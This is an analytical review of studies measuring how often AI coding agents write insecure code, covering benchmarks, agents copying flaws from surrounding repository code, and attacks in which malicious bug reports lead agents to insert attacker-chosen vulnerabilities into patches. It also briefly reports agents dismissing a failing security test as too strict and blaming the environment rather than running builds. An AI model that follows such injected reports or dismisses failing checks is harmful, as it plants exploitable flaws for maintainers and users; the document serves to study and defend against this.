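| Model | Functional pass rate | Correct-and-secure rate | Secure share of working code | Vulnerabilities avoided at all three sizes |
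|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 91.1% | 25.1% | 27.6% | 12.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 89.1% | 24.7% | 27.7% | 8.0% |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 89.3% | 22.0% | 24.6% | 8.0% |
| GLM-5.3 | 87.1% | 21.3% | 24.5% | 7.3% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 73.6% | 18.0% | 24.5% | 6.7% |
| Kimi-K3 | 91.3% | 16.4% | 18.0% | 2.0% |

Kimi-K3 had the highest functional pass rate and the lowest correct-and-secure rate, so a developer who chose an agent by its functional score would have picked the least secure one. DeepSeek's correct-and-secure rate was low because its code failed more often, but when its code worked, it was secure about as often as GLM's. Qwen3.8-Max came third, although some of the researchers work on Alibaba's Qwen team and the model helped write the tests and specifications.

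The six models did not all fail on the same tasks. At least one produced correct and secure code for 198 of the 450 tasks (44%), but all six did so for only 19.

The type of weakness mattered more than the choice of model:

| Weakness family | Vulnerabilities | Correct-and-secure rate, all models |
|---|---|---|
| Memory safety | 24 | 34.3% |
| Path and file handling | 24 | 24.3% |
| Injection | 40 | 23.9% |
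| Deserialization (loading stored objects) | 7 | 19.0% |
| Access control | 24 | 18.3% |
| Input validation and limits | 16 | 14.6% |
| Server-side request forgery | 7 | 2.4% |
| Information exposure | 8 | 0.7% |

The usual defence against a memory error is a check right next to the risky operation, which careful programmers write anyway. Injection flaws can also have a local remedy. One task was to rebuild a service that runs a system command with user-supplied paths. Four models prevented shell injection by passing the paths as separate arguments, but Qwen and Kimi joined them into one string for the shell to interpret. All six versions passed the functional tests.

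In server-side request forgery, an outsider gets a server to fetch something it should not. One task was to restore the part of LocalAI, a program for running language models, that fetches files from an address the user supplies. The address can also point to the server's own disk. The original fix confines such reads to one folder, but all six models wrote code that reads any file. The models did even worse on information exposure, where a program returns data the user should not see, with one success in 144 attempts (the 0.7% in the table).

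Wu and colleagues conclude that agents secure code as a side effect of writing it well and don't think about how someone might attack it after deployment. The specifications may also be partly responsible, because they don't state who may see which data or which files the server may read, and the researchers had disabled the tools agents could have used to ask. A cautious developer would probably still have restricted file access in the LocalAI task, but it is less clear that anyone could guess which field of a record is confidential.

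Larger tasks made the agents' code fail more often, but did not make the working code less secure. GPT-5.6 Sol's correct-and-secure rate rose from 20.0% on function tasks to 30.7% on repository tasks. DeepSeek's fell from 22.7% to 16.0% by the paper's own figures, although the paper describes the rate as flat or rising for every model. DeepSeek's rate fell because more of its code was broken. Among its working solutions, the secure share barely changed (27% and 26%), and that share rose for the other five models. Wu and colleagues suggest that the code around a small gap tends to lead the agent back to the original, vulnerable version, while an agent that builds a whole module chooses its own design.

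Taking more turns did not help either. Claude Fable 5 took the fewest turns per task and had the highest correct-and-secure rate, while Qwen, GLM and Kimi took about twice as many turns. For most models, secure solutions took about as many turns as working but vulnerable ones, but for Qwen and GLM, secure solutions to repository tasks took considerably more turns.

The experts also read 20 failed attempts by each model to find out what had gone wrong. Kimi implemented only what the specification spelled out. When one of its own tests revealed a security problem, it treated the test as too strict. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol often reproduced the project's original code from memory, including the flaw. GLM tended to allow whatever the specification left open, and some of the checks it wrote were never called. DeepSeek made basic errors and sometimes attributed problems to the environment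 instead of running the build scripts. Qwen's failures were mostly functional, such as programs that hung. Twenty attempts per model are enough to show that these patterns exist, but too few to show how common they are.

### Asking for secure code

Wu and colleagues then repeated all 450 tasks with four of the models and added one sentence asking for a secure implementation without plausible vulnerabilities. The correct-and-secure rate rose from 24.7% to 46.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol, from 21.3% to 38.2% for GLM and from 22.0% to 37.6% for Qwen, but only from 18.0% to 19.1% for DeepSeek. Functional pass rates changed by at most 3.2 percentage points.

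The researchers infer that the models lack security knowledge, because most tasks remained insecure even with the reminder. However, the reminder nearly doubled the rate for GPT-5.6 Sol, so in many cases that model could write secure code but had not done so by default. The three models that improved reached about 50% on memory safety, path handling and deserialization. Information exposure and server-side request forgery stayed near the bottom, as one would expect if writing secure code in those categories depends on a rule that nobody has stated.

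Other studies found smaller gains. *CWEval* (2025) reports that a security instruction raised the chance of getting at least one correct and secure program in ten tries by up to 9.8 points. Lagonsin (2026), in *AI coding models make working code, not secure code*, describes a study by Ilya Kabanov, funded by the security company Checkmarx, in which a simple security prompt added only 1 to 8 points on SusVibes. In the original SusVibes experiments, telling agents which types of weakness to watch for, or having them pick the types themselves, improved security by only about 3 points and reduced functionality by up to 7. The models and prompts differ between all of these studies, so it is unclear why LSCBench's gains were larger. Since both of the weakest results come from SusVibes, its tasks or tests may be part of the explanation.

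More elaborate instructions worked better in Kabanov's study. Without them, 24–36% of the answers were correct and secure. Requiring the model to write a threat model (a list of what could be attacked and how) before the code raised this to 43–49%, and a separate security review afterwards raised it to 47–56%. These steps took four to five times as much computation as writing the code alone. In several cases the model's plan included the right defence but its program did not.

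### SusVibes and SecureVibeBench

*Is Vibe Coding Safe?* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents SusVibes, a benchmark of 186 feature requests for 100 open-source Python projects. For each request, the agent has to recreate a piece of code in which the project once had a vulnerability. The hidden security tests come from the commit that fixed it. SWE-agent with Claude Sonnet 4 produced the most working solutions, solving 57% of the tasks, but 79.3% of those solutions were insecure, so it solved only 11.8% of the tasks both correctly and securely. The average correct-and-secure rate over all 12 combinations of agent and model was below 10%.

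Some of these tests may be too strict. Wu and colleagues examined one and found that it checks whether the program calls a particular protective function, so a solution that is secure in another way could fail. Zhao and colleagues did revise their tests to depend less on the original fix.

The newest SusVibes scores come from Endor Labs, which sells a security tool for coding agents. Its *AI Coding Agent Security Benchmark* (2026) uses an extended version of SusVibes with 200 tasks. Endor Labs drops tasks it considers infeasible and rejects solutions when it confirms that the model cheated or recalled the fix from training. In runs from September 2026 or later, Fable 5.1 in Claude Code had a functional pass rate of 87.2% and a correct-and-secure rate of 37.4%. For GPT-6 Astra in Codex, the rates were 82.1% and 34.1%. Fewer than half of each agent's working solutions were secure (42.9% and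 41.5%).

Endor Labs also ran SWE-agent with Claude Sonnet 4 and got a correct-and-secure rate of 7.8%, compared with 11.8% in the original study, so scores from the two sources are not interchangeable. The harness can also affect the score. Claude Opus 4.8 reached 20.7% in Cursor and 14.5% in Claude Code, a difference of only about a dozen tasks, with nearly the same functional pass rate in both.

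*SecureVibeBench* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026), originally called SecureAgentBench, covers C and C++, the languages in which memory errors are most common. Its 105 tasks come from 41 projects in OSS-Fuzz, a service that searches open-source software for crashes by feeding it unusual inputs. For each vulnerability, Chen, Huang and colleagues found the change that had introduced it and gave agents the repository as it stood at that point, with the human developer's original task. They ran an attack to check whether the agent had made the same mistake, and used a static analyzer to look for other weaknesses. They tested five agents with five models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5. The best combination produced correct and secure code for 23.8% of the tasks, though newer models might well do better.

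### CWEval and Veracode

Two other sets of results track models over several generations. Both use short functions and test the model alone, without a harness.

De Moura and colleagues ran 32 models from seven companies on CWEval's 119 tasks, 100 times each. They covered three generations of each company's models, with a large and a small version where possible. Their main measure is the share of all attempts that work but are insecure, which is the functional pass rate minus the correct-and-secure rate. For the newest large models, it ranged from 13% (GPT-5.6 Sol) to 28% (Gemini 3.1 Pro). Gemini's functional pass rate was 94%, so its correct-and-secure rate was about 66%, far higher than any on the repository benchmarks.

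The researchers found that models often use whatever approach the language or the prompt makes easiest. When the task was to verify a signed token, 73% of the working Go programs were insecure because they accepted signing methods they should have refused. Only 4% of the working Python programs were insecure, because the usual library requires the programmer to name a method. Python did worse than JavaScript at loading YAML, a common format for settings files. The Python prompt imported an unsafe loader, and 80% of the working programs were insecure, mostly because they used it. The JavaScript loader is safe by default, and none of the working JavaScript programs had the flaw.

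In eight of the nine comparisons with a statistically significant difference, the smaller model had the wider gap, although Gemini 3.7 Flash did better than the larger Gemini 3.1 Pro.

Veracode, a company that sells security scanners, has published similar figures since July 2025. Its *Spring 2026 GenAI Code Security Update* (2026) describes 80 function-completion tasks, five for each combination of four languages (Java, JavaScript, C# and Python) and four weaknesses. Veracode uses its own static analyzer to judge whether the resulting code is secure. The company reports whether the code is syntactically valid but not whether it does what the task requires, so its "security pass rate" is not a correct-and-secure rate. In October 2026, Veracode (2026) reported an average pass rate of 62%, with Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Sol tied for first at 73%.

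*AI-written code is getting safer, mostly where it was easy* (Vonk, 2026) shows that the average combines sharply different pass rates. Models passed 87.4% of the cryptography tasks and 83.7% of the SQL injection tasks. But they passed only 18% of the tasks on cross-site scripting, where untrusted text ends up as code in a web page, and 12.6% of those on log injection, where an attacker can forge log entries.

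### Why the rates differ

| Benchmark and model | Task | Security oracle | Denominator | Share secure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copilot study (2021) | Short program | CodeQL and manual inspection | All programs | About 60% |
| BaxBench (2025) | Web backend | Exploit tests | Working backends | About 50% |
| CWEval, Gemini 3.1 Pro | One function | Exploit tests | All attempts | 66% |
| Veracode, average of 18 models | One function | Veracode's static analyzer | All attempts, working or not | 62% |
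| SusVibes, Claude Sonnet 4 | Feature in a Python project | Tests based on the original fix | All attempts | 11.8% |
| SusVibes (Endor Labs), Fable 5.1 | Feature in a Python project | Tests based on the original fix | Attempts at feasible tasks | 37.4% |
| SecureVibeBench, best agent | Change to a C or C++ project | Attack and static analyzer | All attempts | 23.8% |
| LSCBench, Claude Fable 5 | Function, file or repository | Exploit tests | All attempts | 25.1% |
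| LSCBench with reminder, GPT-5.6 Sol | Function, file or repository | Exploit tests | All attempts | 46.2% |

The tasks probably explain most of the spread. GPT-5.6 Sol appears in three of these datasets, and its attempts worked but were insecure 13% of the time on CWEval, 47.5% on SusVibes and 64% on LSCBench. The model ran in Codex on the last two and without a harness on CWEval, but the harness alone seems unlikely to explain such a large difference. CWEval's tasks are short exercises about well-known weaknesses. The repository benchmarks use flaws that the developers of real projects missed, and those in LSCBench were chosen for their difficulty.

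A benchmark's average rate also depends on the mix of weaknesses its designers included. The pooled rate for LSCBench's six models would be 34.3% if the benchmark contained only memory errors and 0.7% if it contained only information exposure.

The choice of denominator explains less. Counting only working solutions raises Claude Sonnet 4's rate on SusVibes from 11.8% to 20.7%, because so many of its solutions failed, but raises Claude Fable 5's rate on LSCBench only from 25.1% to 27.6%.

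The way a benchmark checks for vulnerabilities can lower or raise the vulnerability rate it reports. Veracode's benchmark counts a flaw as a pass if its analyzer misses it. SecureVibeBench can fail a program that withstands the attack if its analyzer warns about something else.

### Do newer models write safer code?

In spring 2026, Veracode reported that the share of syntactically valid code had risen from about 50% to 95% since 2023, while security pass rates had stayed between 45% and 55%. *Smarter, but Not Safer* (Cannavale et al., 2026) followed three model families on CWEval and reached a similar conclusion. The gap narrowed for GPT and Claude, but not for Llama.

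The longitudinal study by de Moura and colleagues covered more families and newer models, and found better results. The correct-and-secure rate rose from the first to the newest generation in all seven families. Memorised tasks could account for some of the rise, since CWEval is older than most of the models. OpenAI's gap shrank from 30 to 13 points, while Google's hardly changed.

But the gap understates Google's progress. Gemini 1.5 Pro's code worked in 69% of attempts, and about 31% of all attempts produced code that worked but was insecure, so roughly 45% of its working programs were insecure. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, that share was about 30%, a third lower, so Gemini's code became safer for a developer who merges whatever passes the tests. The gap stayed nearly the same because many more programs worked.

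The rise from 56% in July to 62% in October, which Veracode presents as the first meaningful improvement in the series, is harder to interpret. Veracode's *2026 GenAI Code Security Report* (2026) gives the 56% as the average of more than 100 models tested over four years, whereas the 62% covers 18 models. Vonk also noticed that October's rates for the four weaknesses average 50.4%, and those for the four languages 52.9%. Unequal numbers of tasks could explain this, but the spring update describes an equal number for each combination of weakness and language. If that design is unchanged, both averages should match the overall 62%. July's weakness rates average about 49%, so by that measure the improvement is just over one percentage point.

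The best score has barely risen either. October's 73% was one point above the 72% that Veracode (2025) had reported for GPT-5 Mini in November 2025, although Veracode described the previous high as 68%.

Endor Labs' results suggest a larger and more recent jump. The correct-and-secure rate on SusVibes was 19.6% for Claude Fable 5.0 and 37.4% for Fable 5.1. Part of the difference comes from Endor Labs disqualifying 40 of Fable 5.0's solutions but only 17 of Fable 5.1's, mostly because the newer model recalled fewer fixes from training. Fable 5.0 also timed out often. If the 23 additional disqualified solutions had all been secure, they would account for about 13 of the 18 points. The share of working code that was secure, which is less sensitive to disqualifications, rose from 32.4% to 42.9%.

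The benchmarks that run the code show that newer models more often write code that is both correct and secure. But on CWEval, nearly all models still fail on log injection and a similar flaw in web headers, though preventing either only requires removing line breaks from the input. The newest large models from Google, OpenAI and DeepSeek also do worse than earlier ones on a text-search task because they now treat the user's search term as a pattern, which an attacker can make very slow to process. GPT-5.6 Luna, a small model, is less secure than its predecessor GPT-5 mini on most of the 16 weaknesses the study examined most closely. A company that upgrades its model could therefore lose some protection even if the average improves.

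### Tasks that people got wrong

SusVibes, SecureVibeBench and LSCBench all start from vulnerabilities that people introduced, found and fixed, so their rates do not show what share of all agent-written code is vulnerable. Most changes to a program, such as a new button or a corrected calculation, offer little opportunity for a security flaw. If one change in 50 involved a decision as tricky as those in LSCBench, an agent that got three quarters of these decisions wrong would score 25% on the benchmark but introduce such a flaw in only 1.5% of its changes. Nobody knows the real proportion of such decisions, so the benchmark rates cannot be converted into a rate for ordinary work.

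The selection also distorts comparisons with people. Chen, Huang and colleagues designed SecureVibeBench partly to compare agents fairly with human developers, but it includes only tasks that the original developers failed. Their score is therefore zero by construction, and an agent that scores 23.8% has not been shown to be better. A fair comparison would have to choose the tasks before anyone knew how people had done on them, or give the same tasks to new developers.

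Testing agents on such cases is still useful because an attacker looks for the few places where a program is weak, and one mistake there can be enough, however much harmless code surrounds it. The selection also does not prevent comparing two agents on the same tasks.

Tasks this hard make an attack's effect harder to measure. Even without an attacker, 72% of Claude Fable 5's working solutions on LSCBench contain the flaw, so an attack meant to introduce the same flaws could raise that rate by at most 28 percentage points. The effect would be easier to see on tasks that the agent normally solves securely, using the same model, harness and security oracle with and without the attack.

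## Experiments with insecure code already in the repository

Coding agents can also copy flaws from the code around them. In the experiments by Sun and colleagues at ETH Zurich, every agent wrote vulnerable code more often when related code in the repository was insecure.

### The context-security gap

Related code is existing code that does something similar to the task, such as handling the same kind of input. Sun and colleagues prepared one version of each repository with secure related code (R⁺) and another with related code containing flaws that the new code could share (R⁻). Where the task allowed it, they added a third version with no related code (R⁰). The task description, the place for the new code and the security test were the same in every version.

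If P(R) is the correct-and-secure rate in repository R, averaged over tasks and repeated attempts, then:

- the harm from insecure code is P(R⁰) − P(R⁻)
- the benefit from secure code is P(R⁺) − P(R⁰)
- the context-security gap is P(R⁺) − P(R⁻), the sum of the two

Since nothing else changes between the versions, any gap larger than chance must come from the related code.

### Web applications with unrelated neighbours

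In the first experiment, the agent added a web backend to a folder that held up to five finished applications. The researchers combined 24 application specifications from AutoBaxBench, a benchmark of web backends, with four programming frameworks to make 96 tasks. The neighbouring applications could have some of the same types of weakness as the new one. The agent did not need them for its task, and the prompt did not mention them. For each neighbour, the researchers wrote small patches that removed or restored a flaw, then ran functional and exploit tests on every variant.

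Compared with an empty folder, insecure neighbouring code lowered the correct-and-secure rate by 3.4 percentage points on average, with drops ranging from 2.1 points for Claude Opus 5 to 4.5 for GLM 5.3. Secure neighbouring code raised the rate by 4.4 points on average, with gains ranging from 1.4 points for GLM 5.3 to 9.0 for GPT-5.6 Sol. The average gap between secure and insecure neighbouring code was therefore 7.8 points, and GPT-5.6 Sol had the largest gap, at 12.5 points.

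These effects are small, but their direction was the same for all three agents. Each agent made three attempts per task, so 3.4 points correspond to about ten of 288 attempts. When the prompt told agents to follow the existing style, going from one neighbour to five also increased both the harm and the benefit.

### Missing code in C and C++ projects

The second experiment used real projects, including the video library FFmpeg and the document interpreter Ghostscript. Sun and colleagues started from known memory-safety flaws in CyberGym, a collection of reproducible vulnerabilities. They removed the code containing each flaw, described what it should do without mentioning security, and asked the agent to write the missing code. They hand-edited similar code elsewhere in each project to produce a secure and an insecure version. They then built both versions with the original flawed code and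 with the official fix, to confirm that their edits neither removed the flaw nor opened another route to it.

One task came from OpenSC, a smart card library. The missing code had to append a two-byte identifier to a file path of limited length. A file for another type of card contained almost the same function. In the secure version, that function first checked that there was room for the identifier; the insecure version omitted this check. Sun and colleagues published one GPT-5.6 Sol transcript for each version. In both, the agent found the similar function and copied its logic, so the new code had the check only in the secure version.

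Across 20 such pairs and five agents, the share of secure attempts was on average 35.4 percentage points lower in the insecure version. The gap ranged from 25 to 49 points. It was largest for GPT-5.6 Sol, whose share of secure attempts fell from 91.0% to 42.0%.

The 35.4-point gap should be compared with the 7.8-point gap in the web experiment, since the C and C++ tasks had no version without related code. The difference is still large, and Sun and colleagues attribute it to how much the agent needs the existing code. An agent can write a web service without reading a neighbouring one, but it can't fill in missing FFmpeg code without studying the code around it. The researchers also chose tasks for which a close match existed, so an agent could often copy a whole block with or without its check.

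The scoring probably contributed too. A web backend had to pass every functional test and resist several types of attack, so copying or avoiding one flaw often did not change the result. A C or C++ attempt succeeded if the project built and one known input no longer triggered the flaw.

This lenient check is a weakness of the experiment because code that compiles can pass even if it does the wrong thing or never reaches the dangerous operation. The 91% for GPT-5.6 Sol is therefore not comparable with the correct-and-secure rates on other benchmarks. However, broken code could inflate the rate in both versions, so it is unlikely to explain the 49-point gap.

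The sample is also small, with 20 pairs from five projects, so each pair accounts for five percentage points of an agent's rate. Of 804 CyberGym flaws whose fix changed a single function, 253 had sufficiently similar code elsewhere in the project. The researchers reviewed about 50 of these by hand and kept 20. The gap was therefore measured only where a close match existed. In one version of each pair, hand edits also made the related code consistently secure or insecure, whereas an agent in an ordinary project may find both kinds.

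Some agents may have known the original code from training. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to retrieve it in half its attempts but could not because the test environment had no network access, and GLM mentioned remembering it in 64% of its reasoning traces. Agents would have this knowledge in both versions of a task, so it cannot explain the gap.

### Instructions about style and security

Sun and colleagues also tested three short additions to the prompt. The first told agents to follow the existing structure and code style, the second to be careful not to bring in bugs from existing code, and the third to follow best practices for security.

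| Addition to the prompt | Gap in C and C++ tasks, across five agents |
|---|---|
| None | 25 to 49 points |
| Follow the existing style | 39 to 55 points |
| Be careful with existing code, or follow security best practices | 11 to 32 points |

The style instruction, which told agents to match the project's conventions, made them copy more from neighbouring code, both secure and insecure. In the web experiment, it doubled GLM's loss from insecure neighbours, from 4.5 to 9.0 points, but also increased the gain from secure ones.

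The warning about bugs narrowed the gap for every agent in the C and C++ tasks. In the web experiment, it brought Claude Opus 5 back to its rate without neighbours, helped GLM somewhat and had no effect on GPT-5.6 Sol. Agents also gained less from secure neighbours with this warning than with the style instruction. They seem to have relied less on existing code in general, without getting better at telling secure examples from insecure ones.

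The security hint substantially raised the correct-and-secure rate for web backends without neighbours, as a similar reminder did for most models on LSCBench. In the C and C++ tasks, the hint raised GPT-5.6 Sol's rate to 100% in the secure version but only to 68% in the insecure one. The hint narrowed the gap between the two versions more than the warning did for GLM and both Claude models, but the warning narrowed it more for the two GPT models.

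### Copying a pattern or lowering the standard

An agent might write worse code in a bad repository because it copies particular flaws, or because the poor code around it lowers its overall standard. To separate these explanations, Sun and colleagues surrounded the new web application with code whose types of weakness could not occur in it. The effects were small and inconsistent, even when the agent was told to follow the existing style. When the surrounding code had only one type of weakness, the new code mostly gained flaws of that type. The increase was largest for poorly protected credentials, path traversal and cross-site scripting.

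This favours copying, which differs from an older explanation. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021), the paper that introduced OpenAI's original Codex model, reported that the model wrote buggier code after a prompt containing subtle bugs. *Inverse Scaling* (2023) notes that the gap in code quality between buggy and clean prompts grew with model size. It attributes this to the training data, where buggy code tends to be followed by more buggy code, so a model that predicts text better will also imitate bugs better. On that account, any bad code nearby should lower quality. Current agents, which have had much more training after learning to predict text, seem to be more selective about what they imitate.

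### Knowledge against habit

Sun and colleagues then asked three agents about the flawed C and C++ code they had written in the insecure repositories. They continued each conversation in two branches, asking in one whether the code contained any bugs and in the other why the agent had written it that way. They counted the first answer only if it identified the specific flaw, and the second only if it cited another place in the code with a similar flaw. The last column shows how often an agent's final message had warned about the flaw before they asked.

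| Agent | Named the flaw on review | Credited similar flawed code | Warned unprompted |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM 5.3 | 69.7% | 75.8% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 64.2% | 75.0% | 11.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 75.8% | 78.8% | 0% |

On average, the agents named the flaw in 69.9% of cases and credited similar code in 76.5%. They could therefore recognise most of the flaws they had copied, but had not used that knowledge while writing the code. In the remaining 30% of cases, they may have lacked the knowledge or reviewed the code too quickly.

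These rates come from at most 60 attempts per agent. Every program the agents reviewed was flawed, so the experiment does not show how often they would have reported bugs in sound code. The explanations agents gave afterwards may not be the true causes of their choices, but the main experiment supports them, because changing the related code changed what the agents wrote.

The Codex paper had made a similar argument about knowledge. Its model wrote better code after high-quality prompts, so it was capable of better code than it produced after buggy ones. The paper called this misalignment. It said that confusion caused by the bugs was unlikely to be a large factor, because the training data already contained plenty of poor code.

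Even with no insecure code to copy, models write flaws that they can recognise in review. In *Broken by Default*, Blain and Noiseux (2026) had five older models, including GPT-4o, review 89 programs that the models had written and a mathematical solver had proved vulnerable. The models identified 70 of them (78.7%) as vulnerable. Blain and Noiseux suggest that models learn to write such flaws from training data, since most C code on the internet omits the overflow check that many of these programs lacked. They founded the company that makes the tool used in the study, and all the study's prompts were security-sensitive, but neither fact explains why a model would recognise a flaw it had just written.

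Han, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *SecReason*, examined the reasoning that six open-weight models produced before answering. Even when the reasoning mentioned security, between 5.4% and 61.1% of the working programs were insecure, depending on the model and benchmark. In one run, a model noted that two characters would make a web address invalid, wrote a check that ignored both, reread it and judged it sufficient. A mention of security is weak evidence of knowledge, but in this run the model had stated the exact rule it then left out. *SPLASH* (2026) argues that security knowledge remains inactive while a model writes code and that a separate review prompt activates it. Sun and colleagues likewise suggest adding a review after the code is written, which might catch many copied flaws but would require extra computation.

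### Natural examples and functional tests

*A.S.E 2.0* (Yu, Fan and colleagues, 2026) avoided two of the weaknesses in the C and C++ experiment by using functional tests as well as exploits, and by inserting only insecure examples that already existed in the project. The benchmark has 145 tasks from 51 projects in seven languages. In the main experiments, the model worked without a harness and saw only the parts of the repository the researchers selected.

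For 74 tasks, the project contained code that handled the same kind of input as the task but lacked the necessary check. Yu and colleagues first showed the models the project's relevant safeguards, then added one of these insecure examples. The share of attempts that worked but were exploitable rose by 6.3 percentage points, even though the models could still see the safeguards. Adding irrelevant code of the same length raised it by only 0.6 points. In a separate test, removing one type of safeguard lowered the share of attempts that were both correct and secure by 3.9 to 8.1 points.

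The 6.3 points are far below the 35.4 in the ETH study, but Yu and colleagues added one bad example alongside good code, while Sun and colleagues replaced good code with bad. The natural examples also may resemble the missing code less closely than those in the C and C++ tasks.

Yu and colleagues also let agents explore a repository on their own and recorded what the agents read. The agents were SWE-agent and Claude Code, running models such as GPT-5.4. They saw the relevant safeguard in only 27% to 36% of runs. On tasks where an insecure example existed, they saw one during 43% to 51% of runs. Of their searches, 71% named something functional, such as a file format, and 9% named a security concept. Searching for similar code tends to turn up routines with the same flaw, and it can miss a permission check in a central module that looks nothing like the code being written.

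More context does not necessarily improve results. With one retrieval method, increasing the selected context from 8,000 to 32,000 tokens raised the share of contexts with an insecure example from 41% to 90%, and the correct-and-secure rate fell from 16.6% to 14.6%.

Agents produced working but exploitable code more often in runs where they saw an insecure example (61.6% against 48.4%), although this is only a correlation. Flaws in this benchmark came more often from missing safeguards than from copying. Across the main experiments, 44% of the working but exploitable programs lacked a safeguard that the models had not been shown, while 19% resembled an insecure example in view.

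### A negative result and some older experiments

*SoK* (2025), a survey with its own tests, found little copying of insecure code. It showed six models from 2024 and 2025 either the vulnerable or the patched version of 200 short functions and asked for new code. The vulnerable version raised the rate of flawed output by only 1.0 to 5.5%, which was not statistically significant. An average of 47.8 flaws appeared only after the vulnerable version and 31.2 only after the patched one. The paper calls this symmetrical, but the difference is in the direction copying would produce. The paper also used a detection prompt instead of exploits to find flaws, which could hide a real difference. Even so, the result is a reason not to assume that one short insecure example will always have a large effect.

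In the first Copilot study, *Asleep at the Keyboard?* (2021), Pearce and colleagues tried 17 variations of the prompt for a database query, some of which changed the surrounding code. Sun and colleagues cite this work as showing that a secure or vulnerable example function changes the security of Copilot's completions. *Comment Traps* (2025) found that defective code left in comments led Copilot and Cursor to write more defects, and that telling them to ignore it reduced the defects by at most 21.84%. That study covers defects in general, many of which may not affect security.

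### Suggestions drawn from edits and memory

Some tools collect context that the developer never chose to share. Next-edit suggestions, a feature of code editors such as Cursor, propose the developer's next change based on recent edits, recently viewed files and related code elsewhere in the project. In *Tab, Tab, Bug*, Lyu, Tang and colleagues (2026) put insecure code or secrets into one of these sources at a time and checked whether they reappeared in the suggestions.

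Researchers tested Zeta, the model behind the Zed editor, on reconstructed prompts. They then worked by hand in four editors, including Zed, through ten scenarios for each source of insecure code. When a developer had typed a password into the code and then undone the edit, Zeta suggested the password again in every trial, and the four editors did so in 90% of trials. Insecure code in a test file carried over into production code in every trial. Results varied more for insecure patterns in the edit history. Zeta repeated them in 33% of trials, the three editors other than Zed in 70% to 80%, and Zed in none, although it runs Zeta.

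The researchers built these scenarios to trigger the problem and ran no matching trials with clean context, so the rates do not isolate the effect of the insecure code. Zeta also chose weak cryptography in 90% of trials where the context contained no bad example. The undone password is stronger evidence of that effect, since a model is very unlikely to invent the same password by chance.

An AI system's memory can also carry a developer's insecure habits from one session to the next. *Insecure Coding Preferences in Long-Term Memory* (2026) gave four systems a stored memory of a user's insecure preference before each task. Vulnerability rates rose in all five programming languages tested, while functional correctness improved in most settings.

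Developers often fail to catch such flaws. In a survey by Lyu and colleagues with 269 usable responses, 81.1% of respondents had noticed insecure next-edit suggestions, but only 12.3% said they explicitly checked suggestions for security. Once a developer accepts a flawed suggestion or patch, the next agent can copy from it. Sun and colleagues warn that flaws could multiply this way, whether a contributor introduced the first one carelessly or deliberately. Their experiments cover only one round of changes, so they do not show how quickly flaws would multiply.

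## Attacks through bug reports

Many open-source projects accept bug reports from anyone with an account, and some let a coding agent write a patch straight from the report, so a stranger without write access can still influence the code. Several research groups have tested whether a misleading report can get an agent to write a patch that fixes a real bug but also inserts a flaw chosen by the attacker. In one experiment, SWEADV, about half of attempts produced such a patch.

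### What the attacker controls

In all of these studies, the attacker can read the public code and submit a report, but cannot edit the repository, the tests or the agent. In Chen and colleagues' SWExploit attack, the attacker can also see the agent's patch and revise the report up to ten times. *When "Correct" Is Not Safe* (Peng, Song and colleagues, 2025) allows only one submission, because a string of unusual reports might attract attention. In SWEADV, from *Adversarial Testing of Automated Program Repair Agents for Security Vulnerabilities* (Trad, Chen and colleagues, 2026), the attacker does not know which agent the project uses, so the same reports have to work against all the agents.

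The attack also requires the patch to be merged. Chen and colleagues assume that the project merges patches automatically once the tests pass, or that the reviewer is careless. This is plausible, since many agent-written pull requests receive no explicit review, but maintainers may check a patch more carefully if it was prompted by a stranger's bug report.

An attack succeeds if the patch passes the functional tests and contains the intended flaw. Chen and colleagues mainly report successful attacks as a share of the patches that fixed the bug, not of all attempts. The bugs come from SWE-bench, a collection of real bugs in Python projects, with tests for checking whether a patch fixes each one.

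### An early study with 51 reports

In *Adversarial Bug Reports as a Security Risk*, Przymus, Happe and Cito (2025) gave 51 malicious bug reports to SWE-agent, an open-source coding agent, running Claude Sonnet 4. Two security experts checked the patches, 46 (90%) of which did what the attacker wanted.

The 90% figure includes attacks that were not meant to make the code vulnerable. Thirteen of the reports were meant only to waste the project's time and computing budget, and ten targeted the servers that build and test the project. The other 28 were meant to put a flaw into the software itself, half of them by getting the agent to undo an earlier security fix. Of these 28, 23 succeeded (82%).

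These reports did not have to describe a genuine bug, and patches counted even if they failed the tests. Seven of the 14 patches written in response to requests to undo a security fix failed the project's existing test suite, perhaps because developers often add a test when they fix a vulnerability. Four of the other 14 patches also failed.

### SWExploit

Chen and colleagues started from real bugs, so the agent had something to fix. They tested 12 combinations of three agents and five models from 2024 and 2025 on SWE-bench Lite, a set of 300 tasks. In the main experiment, the flaw let an attacker run operating system commands.

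Between 71% and 91% of the patches that fixed the bug contained the flaw, depending on the combination. For three other attack methods, the rate never exceeded 20%. The researchers used the static analyzer Bandit to detect the flaw, and counted it only if other code called the flawed code. Bandit is probably more reliable here than on ordinary code, because the researchers knew which flaw to look for and Bandit has rules for it.

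The researchers also ran exploit tests, and the rates were much lower. The table shows the results for mini-SWE-agent. The last column is the second multiplied by the fourth, which is the share of all attempts that fixed the bug and were demonstrably exploitable.

| Model | Bugs fixed | Fixes with the flaw (Bandit) | Fixes exploited | Fixed and exploited, of all attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 17% | 75% | 33% | 6% |
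| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 41% | 80% | 10% | 4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 48% | 78% | 53% | 25% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 11% | 91% | 73% | 8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | 74% | 46% | 14% |

The widely quoted 91% is the attack's success rate among correct patches from Gemini 2.0 Flash, which fixed only 11% of the bugs, or about 33 of 300. An attacker who wanted a patch that a project would merge would have succeeded three times as often against Claude Sonnet 4, even though the rate among that model's correct patches was lower.

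The exploit rates are lower bounds because the researchers tried only a few inputs on each patch. Even so, the gap between Bandit's results and the exploit tests is large for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Bandit found the flaw in 80% of its correct patches, and the exploit tests succeeded on 10%.

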